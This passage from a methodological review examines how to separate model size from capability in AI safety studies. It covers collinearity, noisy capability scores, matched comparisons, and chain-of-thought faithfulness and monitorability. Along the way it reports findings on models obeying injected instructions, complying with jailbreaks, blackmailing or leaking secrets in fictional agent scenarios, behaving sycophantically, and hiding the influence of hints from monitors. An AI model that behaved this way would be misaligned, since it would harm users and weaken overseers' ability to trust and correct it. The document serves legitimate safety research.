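Larger models did less harm in Therapy Talk and more in the other two environments. If the regression correctly separates size from capability, the reduced harm in Therapy Talk is associated with size, and the added harm in Action Advice mainly with capability. Eshuijs and colleagues attributed the reversal partly to how a model can recognise a gameable user. In Therapy Talk the prompt describes the user as insecure and easily persuaded, while in the other two environments the model has to infer this from the user's writing style. That inference plausibly requires capability, which would explain why capability matters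 more there.

These results depend heavily on the assumed correlation between size and capability. If it is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation for size in Action Advice drops from 0.34 to zero. In Therapy Talk, the partial correlation for capability rises from 0.13 to 0.53, so more capable models would look more harmful after controlling for size, although the raw correlation is negative. With only 11 models, the partial correlations also have very wide intervals. For size in Action Advice, the interval runs from −0.36 to 0.80, assuming size and capability correlate at 0.8.

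### Collinearity

The example reacts so strongly to small changes because size and capability move together, a problem statisticians call collinearity. A regression can learn about size at equal capability only from models whose size is out of line with their capability. If there are few such models, the estimate rests on small differences. The variance inflation factor expresses the damage:

variance inflation = 1 / (1 − r²)

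Here r is the correlation between size and capability. The standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) grows with the square root of this factor. The table uses three correlations from work on capability scores. Its last column shows how many models a study would need to be as precise as one with 13 models whose size and capability were uncorrelated.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Variance inflation | Standard error | Models needed |
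|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Parameter count and the main factor in 29 models' benchmark results | 2.0 | × 1.4 | 25 |
| 0.90 | Invented example above | 5.3 | × 2.3 | 68 |
| 0.965 | Compute and capability in Ren and colleagues' base models | 14.5 | × 3.8 | 189 |

In a model family such as Pythia, where training compute is proportional to parameter count, the variance inflation factors for both variables are infinite, so regression cannot separate their effects.

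Dropping capability from the equation reduces the standard error, but the regression then estimates the total effect of size rather than its direct effect. If Kearns is right that capability scores largely stand in for size, a researcher who keeps one in the equation may in effect be controlling for size itself. The remedy is to find models whose size and capability don't rise together, such as small models that are unusually capable, or to compare only models of equal ability.

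### Noise in the capability score

Errors in the capability score bias the regression estimates, whereas collinearity only makes them imprecise. Suppose behaviour depends only on capability, with a correlation of 0.7, and size correlates with true capability at 0.9. The correlation between size and behaviour is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and their partial correlation, controlling for true capability, is exactly zero.

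Now suppose the researcher has only a noisy score with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variation reflects true capability. Noise weakens both of the score's correlations, so their product falls from 0.63 to 0.63 × 0.8 = 0.504. The partial correlation becomes (0.63 − 0.504) / √(0.352 × 0.608) = 0.27. The regression has removed only part of capability's influence, and the rest appears as an effect of size because size correlates with it.

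The spurious effect is 0.16 at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.47 at 0.5. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, a study from nutrition research, concludes from derivations and simulations that the exceptions some researchers had suggested, in which noisier controls do not leave more bias, are an artefact.

Testing more models makes the false conclusion more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found the highest error rates, sometimes approaching 100%, in large samples with moderately reliable measures. In the example above, a study of 13 models would report a significant direct effect of size about 13% of the time. This rises to about 78% with 100 models and 97% with 200, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same incorrect partial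 correlation, 0.27.

In studies of open models, the bias usually favours size, because parameter counts are exact and capability scores are not. For closed models, errors in outside estimates of size can also lead the regression to attribute part of a real size effect to capability. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, an epidemiological study, likewise warns that errors in confounders can bias a main effect in either direction. Researchers therefore cannot assume that their estimate is conservative.

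We observe capability, the mediator here, only through the test scores that result from it. Cinelli and colleagues' diagrams suggest that controlling for a consequence of a mediator partly controls for the mediator itself. A size coefficient adjusted for MMLU therefore lies somewhere between the total and the direct effect, depending on how well MMLU captures the kind of capability that matters for the behaviour.

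### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* applies this kind of adjustment to safety tests for AI agents, using four benchmarks and up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behavior in records of an agent's actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful multi-step tasks. AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions, covered only five models, too few for any conclusion.

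The capability score is the average of standardised results on 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. The researchers ran both tests themselves, which raised MMLU's weight in a principal component analysis of the safety and capability scores to 0.74, from 0.42 with the developers' published figures. Their MMLU results also had little random error. Two random halves of the questions ranked the models almost identically, and the estimated reliability of the whole test was 0.96.

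They then compared each safety benchmark with three outside measures. The first is success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The second is how often a model avoids blackmail or leaking secrets across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third is how safely it responds to 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak prompts.

To adjust for capability, the researchers ranked the models on the benchmark, on the outside measure and on capability. They fitted one line predicting benchmark rank from capability rank and another predicting rank on the outside measure from capability rank. They then correlated the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted ranks. For example, a model that is predicted to rank 12th in resisting jailbreaks but actually ranks 18th has a residual of 6. This partial correlation is positive when models that do better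 than their capability predicts on one test also tend to do so on the other.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail or leaking | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models completed more tasks but were more likely to blackmail or leak. Across the 20 models with both results, capability's correlations with usefulness and with this kind of safety differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, so the two relationships were clearly different in this sample.

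The only adjusted association distinguishable from chance is between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, at +0.72. Capability was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance, so adjusting for it removed little of the association. The researchers interpret the result modestly, because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests and should therefore agree. When they resampled whole developers instead of single models, the interval was +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored as very safe, the interval would include zero.

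AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The safest model on it was Llama-3.1-8B, which has one of the lowest GPQA scores in the comparison, so incompetence may explain part of that result. When the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with the refusal rate, the partial correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so failed attempts do not account for most of the correlation.

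The other adjusted results are inconclusive because the study was too small. With 18 models, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.62 or more. The interval for AgentHarm and task success, for instance, runs from −0.79 to +0.23. The results also depend on how R-Judge is scored. Across the same 18 models, its partial correlation with avoiding blackmail was +0.41 when the score counted only correctly cleared safe records and −0.46 when it counted only correctly flagged unsafe ones.

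### Small samples and developer differences

The audit also found that correlations seen in a few models can disappear when more are added. Among 7 models, those that did well on R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of 7 models from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge's score for clearing safe records also fell, from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

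In July 2026 the researchers added newer models to check the link between capability and blackmail. The correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 across 40 models from 12 developers, and was +0.07 among the 19 new models alone. This does not establish a change, because the interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to +0.78. The original correlation was also compatible with zero. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance strengthened from +0.08 to +0.34, but that change was equally uncertain.

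Large differences between developers remained after the adjustment. o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly equal capability scores but avoided blackmail and leaking in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. Across seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for roughly a third (0.34) of the variation in blackmail avoidance that capability didn't explain, and more than half (0.57) of the unexplained variation in jailbreak resistance. The researchers don't claim that developers' choices cause these gaps, since MMLU and GPQA may miss agentic skills that also differ between developers.

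Even the direction of the trend differed between developers. More capable models avoided blackmail more often at Anthropic (+0.71 across five models) and OpenAI (+0.59 across eight), and less often at Qwen (−0.90 across five) and Mistral (−1.00 across four). These samples are tiny, and four models would fall into a perfectly reversed order by chance one time in 24. The average across six developers was −0.14, but few of them had a value near it.

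The audit adjusts only for capability, not size, and it could hardly include size because many of its models are closed. It therefore shows how much of a safety score remains after accounting for knowledge, but not whether size explains any of the remainder.

### Family intercepts and slopes

Researchers can give each model family its own intercept so that differences between developers don't distort the slope. These differences can be large. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Qwen models scored 77 to 91% on a set of instruction-following scenarios and Gemma models scored 3 to 20%, and the gap of about 75 points stayed nearly constant across model sizes.

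The adjustment can also remove a real effect of capability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at −0.47 with attack success and at +0.84 with a cultural sensitivity score. After the researchers subtracted the average for each model and each language, the correlations shrank to −0.03 and +0.23. Most of the original link therefore came from stable differences between models or between languages. But if some models are safer because they are more capable, subtracting each model's average removes that effect too, leaving only differences between languages within the same model.

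Family intercepts have the same drawback. A family with one model contributes nothing to the estimated size slope, because its intercept can fit that model exactly. If the largest models in a study have no smaller models in their families, they have effectively no influence on that slope.

A mixed-effects model is a compromise. Instead of estimating each family's intercept separately, it assumes that the intercepts vary around a common average and estimates how widely. Families with few models are pulled towards the average, while large families mostly follow their own data. It can treat slopes in the same way, so that size may matter more in some families than in others:

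outcome = (a + a_family) + (b + b_family) × size

Here a and b are the average intercept and slope, and a_family and b_family are each family's departures from them.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, fitted such a regression to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to one trillion parameters. The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto gave each model up to 10,000 such dilemmas, varying nine factors such as the victims' age and whether they were crossing legally, and calculated how much each factor changed the model's choices. The outcome, D, is the distance between a model's nine values and the human ones. D measures misalignment only loosely, because it compares a model with the average participant, and the participants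 were mostly from Western countries.

Across all 75 configurations, D scales as size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to human preferences. Size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of D. Takemoto then fitted four nested regressions, each adding one term to the previous one. All four include family intercepts and slopes.

| Model | Terms | Coefficient on size | Did the added term help? | AIC | BIC |
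|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Size | −0.096 | | −126.6 | −112.7 |
| B | A + release date | −0.096 | No (p = 0.76) | −124.7 | −108.5 |
| C | B + extended reasoning | −0.101 | Yes (p = 0.007) | −130.0 | −111.4 |
| D | C + size × reasoning | −0.120 | Yes (p = 0.025) | −133.0 | −112.1 |

AIC and BIC measure how badly a regression fits and add a penalty for each extra term, so lower values are better. The effect of size remained after each added term and grew slightly. Adding release date did not improve the regression. Extended reasoning brought models closer to human preferences, especially small models. In regression D, a tenfold increase in size shortens the distance to human preferences by about 24% for standard models and 14% for reasoning models.

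The evidence for the more complicated models is weaker than the p-values suggest. BIC, which penalises extra terms more heavily, is slightly better for model A, which uses size alone. An effect of release date would also have been hard to detect, since 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Takemoto adds that better training over time may work largely through larger models, in which case size would partly mediate the effect of release date.

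The family terms are also limited because there are only five families, and one of them, "Other", gives developers as different as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral a single intercept. The estimated correlation between the families' intercepts and slopes is −1.00, a common sign that there is too little data to estimate both. Some of the 75 configurations are versions of one model, or the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so they are not independent. Parameter counts for the closed models are third-party estimates.

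Takemoto did not include a capability score, so the coefficient of −0.120 is closer to the total effect of size than to its direct effect. Adding a score that correlated with size at 0.9 would raise the coefficient's standard error from 0.016 to roughly 0.037. A direct effect of −0.120 would still be about three standard errors from zero. But if three quarters of the effect went through capability, the remaining −0.03 would be smaller than its standard error, and too small to distinguish from zero with 75 configurations.

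## Matched comparisons of size and capability

A matched comparison separates size from capability by comparing the behaviour of models that are equal on one and differ on the other. A regression does this by fitting one equation to all the models at once. Matching doesn't assume that any relationship is a straight line, and readers can see exactly which models a conclusion rests on.

If a small model and a large one are equally capable, a difference in their behaviour is evidence of a direct effect of size, one that does not depend on capability. Size cannot explain a difference in behaviour between two models of the same size but different capability. Researchers can also match by item, counting only the questions or problems that a model got right, to exclude failures of ability from the measure.

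| Design | What is equal | What differs | What may also differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large model with the same score | Capability | Size | Training data, recipe, release date |
| Base and post-trained version | Size, pretraining | Capability | Answer format, willingness to refuse |
| Checkpoints from one training run | Size, architecture | Amount of training, capability | Type of training data, if it changes during the run |
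| Original and quantised copy | Number of weights, training | Precision, capability | Little else |
| Only items the model solved | Success on each item | Size or capability | Which items remain |

Models matched only on size can still behave very differently. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often twelve open reasoning models admit that a hint in the prompt influenced them. Two of the models have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ-32B admitted it 56.3% of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 81.0%. Across all twelve, the number of active parameters accounted for only 7% of the variation in this rate. A matched pair therefore needs a similar training history as well as a similar size.

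### Why larger models seemed less faithful

Most work on matching concerns chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before it answers. A developer could read these steps to catch a model planning something harmful, but this only works if the answer depends on them. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning depends on its size. They had a series of chat models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning, and counted how often the two answers agreed. They argued that if reasoning never changes a model's answer, the model probably settled on the answer first, and there is no strong reason to trust the reasoning as an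 explanation.

On seven of eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, so the larger model looked less faithful. On six of the tasks, the 13-billion model also changed its answer more often than the smaller models did. Lanham and colleagues suspected a floor effect, in which the small models were too weak to show the behaviour. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, so their answers were less likely to depend on it.

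"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested addition problems of varying difficulty, comparing models' answers with and without written reasoning. Larger models changed their answers less often on each kind of sum, and a model of any given size changed its answers less often on easier sums. This suggests that what matters is how hard the task is for the model, which depends on its capability. The measure can also mislead, because a model that can add two numbers without writing anything down will give the same answer either way, and will count as unfaithful even if its written steps describe the calculation correctly.

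Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three open families and found a second problem at the other end of the scale. Weak models often prefer a particular letter. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and so looks completely unfaithful, although it has barely read the question. They corrected for this by shuffling the answer options and checking how often the model still picked the same letter:

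normalised unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

A model that always picks A has a numerator and denominator of 1, so its normalised score is 1. A model that knows every answer also has a numerator of 1, but when four options are randomly shuffled, the correct answer keeps its letter a quarter of the time, so its normalised score is 1 / 0.25 = 4. Without normalisation, the two models get the same score.

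After this correction, the smallest models in the Pythia family no longer stood out as unfaithful. But accuracy now accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised measure, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected measure. The worked example shows that part of this link is built in, because the denominator falls as a model gets better at the questions. Bentham and colleagues concluded that researchers should be wary of using changed answers to measure faithfulness at all.

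Their results are also evidence against a fixed size threshold. The decline in measured faithfulness began at 13 billion parameters in the original series, at about 1 billion in Pythia, and somewhere below 7 billion in Llama 2. Larger Llama 2 models looked less faithful with or without the correction, but that family has only three sizes.

### Xin's box-swap experiment

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) avoided these problems with a task in which every intermediate step has one correct answer. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps. The model writes down the full arrangement after each swap and then gives the final one. Xin replaced one arrangement in the model's reasoning with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue.

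Suppose a model has correctly written B, A, C, D, and the last instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2. Xin changes the written line to D, A, C, B. A model that works from the edited line will answer A, D, C, B, while one that has kept track of the letters some other way will give the correct answer, A, B, C, D. Reliance is the share of edited runs in which both the remaining steps and the answer follow from the wrong arrangement. Xin's measure of capability, called step accuracy here, is the share of unedited runs that are correct up to the point of the edit.

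The study covers 25 open models: five sizes of Qwen3, each before and after post-training, three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, eight OLMo 2 checkpoints, and a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B. Each model attempted 1,800 problems. Xin excludes embedding weights from the parameter count, which puts Qwen3-1.7B at 1.4 billion.

The task requires written reasoning. When Xin asked for the answer alone, all the capable models did no better than chance (1 in 24) on problems with four or more swaps. On two-swap problems, accuracy without written reasoning rose with size, from 9% to 58% across the post-trained Qwen3 models.

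Here, larger models relied more on their reasoning. Reliance rose from 0.16 in the smallest Qwen3 base model to 0.97 in the largest, and it also rose with size in the other two families. Xin attributes the difference from the earlier finding to question difficulty. A large model can ignore its reasoning on a question it can answer without any, but not on one it can solve only by writing down the steps. Xin therefore expects reliance to start falling once models can do long chains of swaps internally.

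Across all 25 models, reliance and step accuracy have a correlation of 0.99. Xin concludes that capability is the main driver of reliance, and that equally capable models rely on their reasoning to about the same degree, whatever their size or family. Six pairs of models in the published figures differ in size but have nearly the same step accuracy (within 0.013, and above 0.5).

| Smaller and larger model | Size (billions) | Step accuracy | Reliance |
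|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base, Llama 3.2-3B | 1.4, 2.8 | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 3-4B | 1.4, 3.2 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B (4-bit copy), Qwen3-8B | 3.6, 7.0 | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B base, Qwen3-8B base | 3.6, 7.0 | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Gemma 3-12B, Qwen3-14B base | 10.8, 13.2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Gemma 3-12B, Qwen3-14B | 10.8, 13.2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00 |

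Across the six pairs, the larger model's reliance is lower by 0.003 on average, which is effectively no difference. The clearest case is Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3-4B, which have equal reliance although Gemma is more than twice the size. These results support Xin's view that size has little effect once capability is equal.

Comparing models of equal size gives a less tidy result.

| Models of equal size | Step accuracy | Reliance |
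|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B: base, post-trained | 0.53, 0.93 | 0.38, 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B: original, 4-bit copy | 0.96, 0.88 | 0.91, 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B: base, post-trained | 0.98, 0.89 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.73, 0.94 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, post-training raised step accuracy by 0.40 and reliance by 0.47. Size cannot explain these increases, since both versions have the same number of weights. The 4-bit copy is slightly worse on both measures, which fits the capability explanation. But post-training lowered the step accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 0.09 without lowering its reliance. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B are close in both size and step accuracy, yet their reliance differs by 0.22, so reliance also depends on model family.

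More than half of that gap comes from formatting. After the edit, 13% of Llama's runs contained no readable answer, compared with 1% of Qwen's. Another 12% of Llama's runs ended in some other wrong answer, compared with 4% of Qwen's. Both kinds of failure lower a model's reliance score, though neither shows that the model ignored its written steps.

### Does size still matter on solved problems?

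The correlation of 0.99 is partly mechanical, because reliance and step accuracy both require the model to carry out swaps correctly. Suppose two models always work from the written arrangement, but one performs each swap correctly 99% of the time and the other 90%. If eight swaps remain after the edit, the first follows the edit through to the end in 0.99⁸ = 92% of runs and the second in 0.90⁸ = 43%. Their reliance scores are far apart even though both models depend entirely on what they wrote. This kind of circularity can affect any capability score, and it is strong here because reliance and step accuracy come from the same task.

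To separate size from correctness, Xin recalculated reliance using only the problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Among the 12 models with step accuracy of at least 0.5, this measure still had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with size (p = 0.002). Xin takes this as evidence that size matters beyond correctness.

The published figures do not support that conclusion well. Across the same 12 models, step accuracy correlates at 0.88 with reliance on solved problems and at 0.72 with size. Controlling for step accuracy with the partial correlation formula lowers the correlation between size and reliance from 0.80 to 0.49, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.84. Because the interval includes zero, size could have no effect of its own. The correlation between step accuracy and reliance is 0.74 after controlling for size.

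The restriction to solved problems also removes only part of the mechanical link. It guarantees that the steps before the edit were correct, but the model still has to perform the swaps after the edit, where most failures happen. In the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, 38% of edited runs followed the wrong arrangement, 5% returned to the true one, and 56% ended in a different mistake.

A better test of dependence might count only the runs that ended coherently, either by following the edit or by returning to the truth. Of these, about 88% followed the edit for Qwen3-1.7B base, 94% for Llama 3.2-3B, and 97% or more for every other capable model with a published breakdown. By this measure, nearly all capable models from about 3 billion parameters upwards depend on their written steps, and the shares are too close to 100% to rise much with size. This is only a rough check, because it uses rounded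 figures and leaves out most runs from the weakest models.

### Models at the floor

Xin included the OLMo 2 checkpoints to vary the amount of training while keeping size fixed. The other model families in the study have no public checkpoints from pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, none of the five checkpoints exceeded 1.4% step accuracy, although the last was trained on about twelve times as much text as the first. At 7 billion parameters, step accuracy was about 3% after both 1.9 and 2.9 trillion tokens of training, and 20% in the final release.

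Reliance was close to zero in most of these checkpoints, but that doesn't show whether they would use their reasoning if they could do the task. Counting only solved problems doesn't help, because the 1-billion-parameter checkpoints each had only 11 to 25 usable problems out of 1,800. The final 7-billion-parameter model had 356, and followed the edit in 30% of them. The improvement in that model is hard to interpret, because its training ended with a stage heavy in mathematics, which changed the type of text along with the amount.

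Floor effects can make a sweep misleading in either direction. Weak models looked unfaithful in Lanham and colleagues' data, but they look safe on sabotage tests. A matched comparison that includes such models pairs a small model that cannot show the behaviour with a larger one that can.

### Matching item by item

Other safety researchers use methods similar to Xin's restriction to solved problems. Sycophancy studies often ask a model a question, suggest a wrong answer and see whether the model changes its answer. If the model never knew the answer, a change isn't evidence of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the questions that a model answers correctly without a suggestion.

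Yao and colleagues also account for firmness, because two models can both be right but differ in how strongly they favor their answers. They measure firmness as a lead, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's answer and that of the suggested one. A model that gives these 90% and 10% has a lead of ln(9) = 2.2, and one that gives them 60% and 40% has a lead of 0.4. A suggestion that reduces both leads by 1 changes only the second model's answer, so the share of changed answers makes the first model look more resistant even though the suggestion moved both by the same amount. They therefore sort each model's known questions into five groups by firmness and compare the effects of suggestions within each group.

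One study compared 13 checkpoints from five lineages, from the base model through the stages of post-training. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the differences between them. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Base models rarely gave up an answer when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, but every post-trained model did so more often than its base model, however firm the objection. These two forms of sycophancy therefore arise at different stages of training, which comparing models of different sizes would not reveal.

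Honesty tests can separate lying from inaccuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first elicits what a model believes and then checks whether it says something else under pressure, so a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but doesn't count as lying. Accuracy rose with training compute, but honesty did not reliably rise.

Separating right answers from wrong ones makes a large difference when measuring the faithfulness of written reasoning. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed 1,303 pieces of reasoning from four models, which people had labelled as faithful or not. The labellers judged 233 of the 514 with wrong answers unfaithful (45%), compared with 107 of the 789 with right answers (14%). If those two rates applied to every model, a model that answers half the questions correctly would have unfaithful reasoning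 29% of the time, and one that answers 90% correctly would have it 17% of the time. The more capable model would look more faithful overall, even though both models had the same rate for right answers and the same rate for wrong ones. This trend is the opposite of the one Lanham and colleagues found, because the labellers judged the reasoning itself and not whether it changed the answer.

Matching by item can leave very few items, as it did for the OLMo 2 checkpoints. When a study keeps only failures, better-behaved models have fewer items left to study. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly, answered correctly again after the options were swapped, and then got wrong under pressure. When the pressure was an objection without any content, Gemma-2-9B-it changed its answer on only 0.8% of known questions. That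 left 12 examples, so the study dropped that condition for the model.

The other problem is that each model is tested on its own selection of questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model gives in to an objection on 10% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. A weak model that can solve only the easy questions will give in 10% of the time, while a strong model that can solve them all will give in 20% of the time. The strong model looks more sycophantic, even though the two give in equally often on questions of the same difficulty. Counting only the questions that both models solved removes this difference. In Xin's study, the smallest Qwen3 base model had correct steps on about 390 of the 1,800 problems and the largest on nearly all of them, so their figures for solved problems come from quite different sets.

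### Monitorability at matched capability

Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what influenced its answer. It is closer to what safety researchers need than reliance is, because a model could depend on its written steps and still omit the reason for choosing them.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two models of fixed size (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At intervals they tested each model's ability on standard benchmarks. They also planted hints in other questions to see whether a second model, the monitor, could detect from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75%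 scores 0.60.

The training runs give little evidence that monitorability comes from capability. Ability improved in most runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and changed sign. In mathematics, the correlation was positive for the smaller model and negative for the larger one. The type of training data mattered more. Adding a final stage of instruction-following tasks to a training mix that had none raised the 4-billion-parameter model's best monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57.

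In other experiments by Xiong and colleagues, capability and monitorability sometimes moved in opposite directions and sometimes together. Allowing the smaller model to write longer answers during mathematics training made it slightly more capable but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Training it on very hard problems left it less capable and less monitorable (0.21 against 0.39) than training it on easy ones. Capability alone therefore predicts monitorability poorly in these two models. However, neither model is large, and the checkpoints within a run share most of their training, so a correlation across them rests on less evidence than the number of points suggests.

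*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025) compares a larger model set to reason briefly with a smaller one set to reason at length, so that the two perform about equally well. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more compute to answer. The comparison is useful to a developer choosing between the two models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The smaller model also wrote more reasoning, and the paper also found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

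### Overlap, noise and the number of pairs

Matched pairs are hard to find because capability rises with size in most families. A researcher who wants a small model as capable as a large one usually has to take it from a newer generation or another developer, so the training recipe differs too. In Xin's study, four of the six pairs matched on step accuracy combine models from different families. One of the other two uses a 4-bit copy, so the only same-family pair at Xin's default precision is the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3.

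Models can also match on one test and differ on a harder one. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3-4B have step accuracies of 0.934 and 0.937, but on the longest problems, which have 24 swaps, they answer correctly 45% and 30% of the time. By that measure the smaller model is more capable, so the two are no longer matched on capability. The problem is worse near the top of the scale, because two models with step accuracies of 0.998 may differ greatly in abilities that the task is too easy to reveal.

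Random error in the capability score biases the match in a predictable direction. Suppose small models average 40 points on a test and large ones 70, and that 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real ability. A researcher matches a small model and a large model that both score 55. The small model scored far above its group's average and was probably somewhat lucky, so its true ability is likely to be about 40 + 0.8 × 15 = 52. The large one was probably unlucky, and its true ability is likely to be about 70 − 0.8 × 15 = 58. The models have the same score but differ by about 6 points in estimated ability, and the researcher will attribute some of that difference to size. Regression has the same weakness when the capability score is noisy. Testing both models again on new questions and matching on both results would reduce the error.

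The small number of pairs limits the precision of this comparison. Xin tested each model on enough problems to estimate its reliance to within about 0.02, but the differences between matched models range much more widely, from −0.10 to +0.07. Across the six pairs, the average difference is −0.003, with an interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.05 even if the pairs are treated as independent, though two of them share a model. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take nearly 30 pairs with the same spread.
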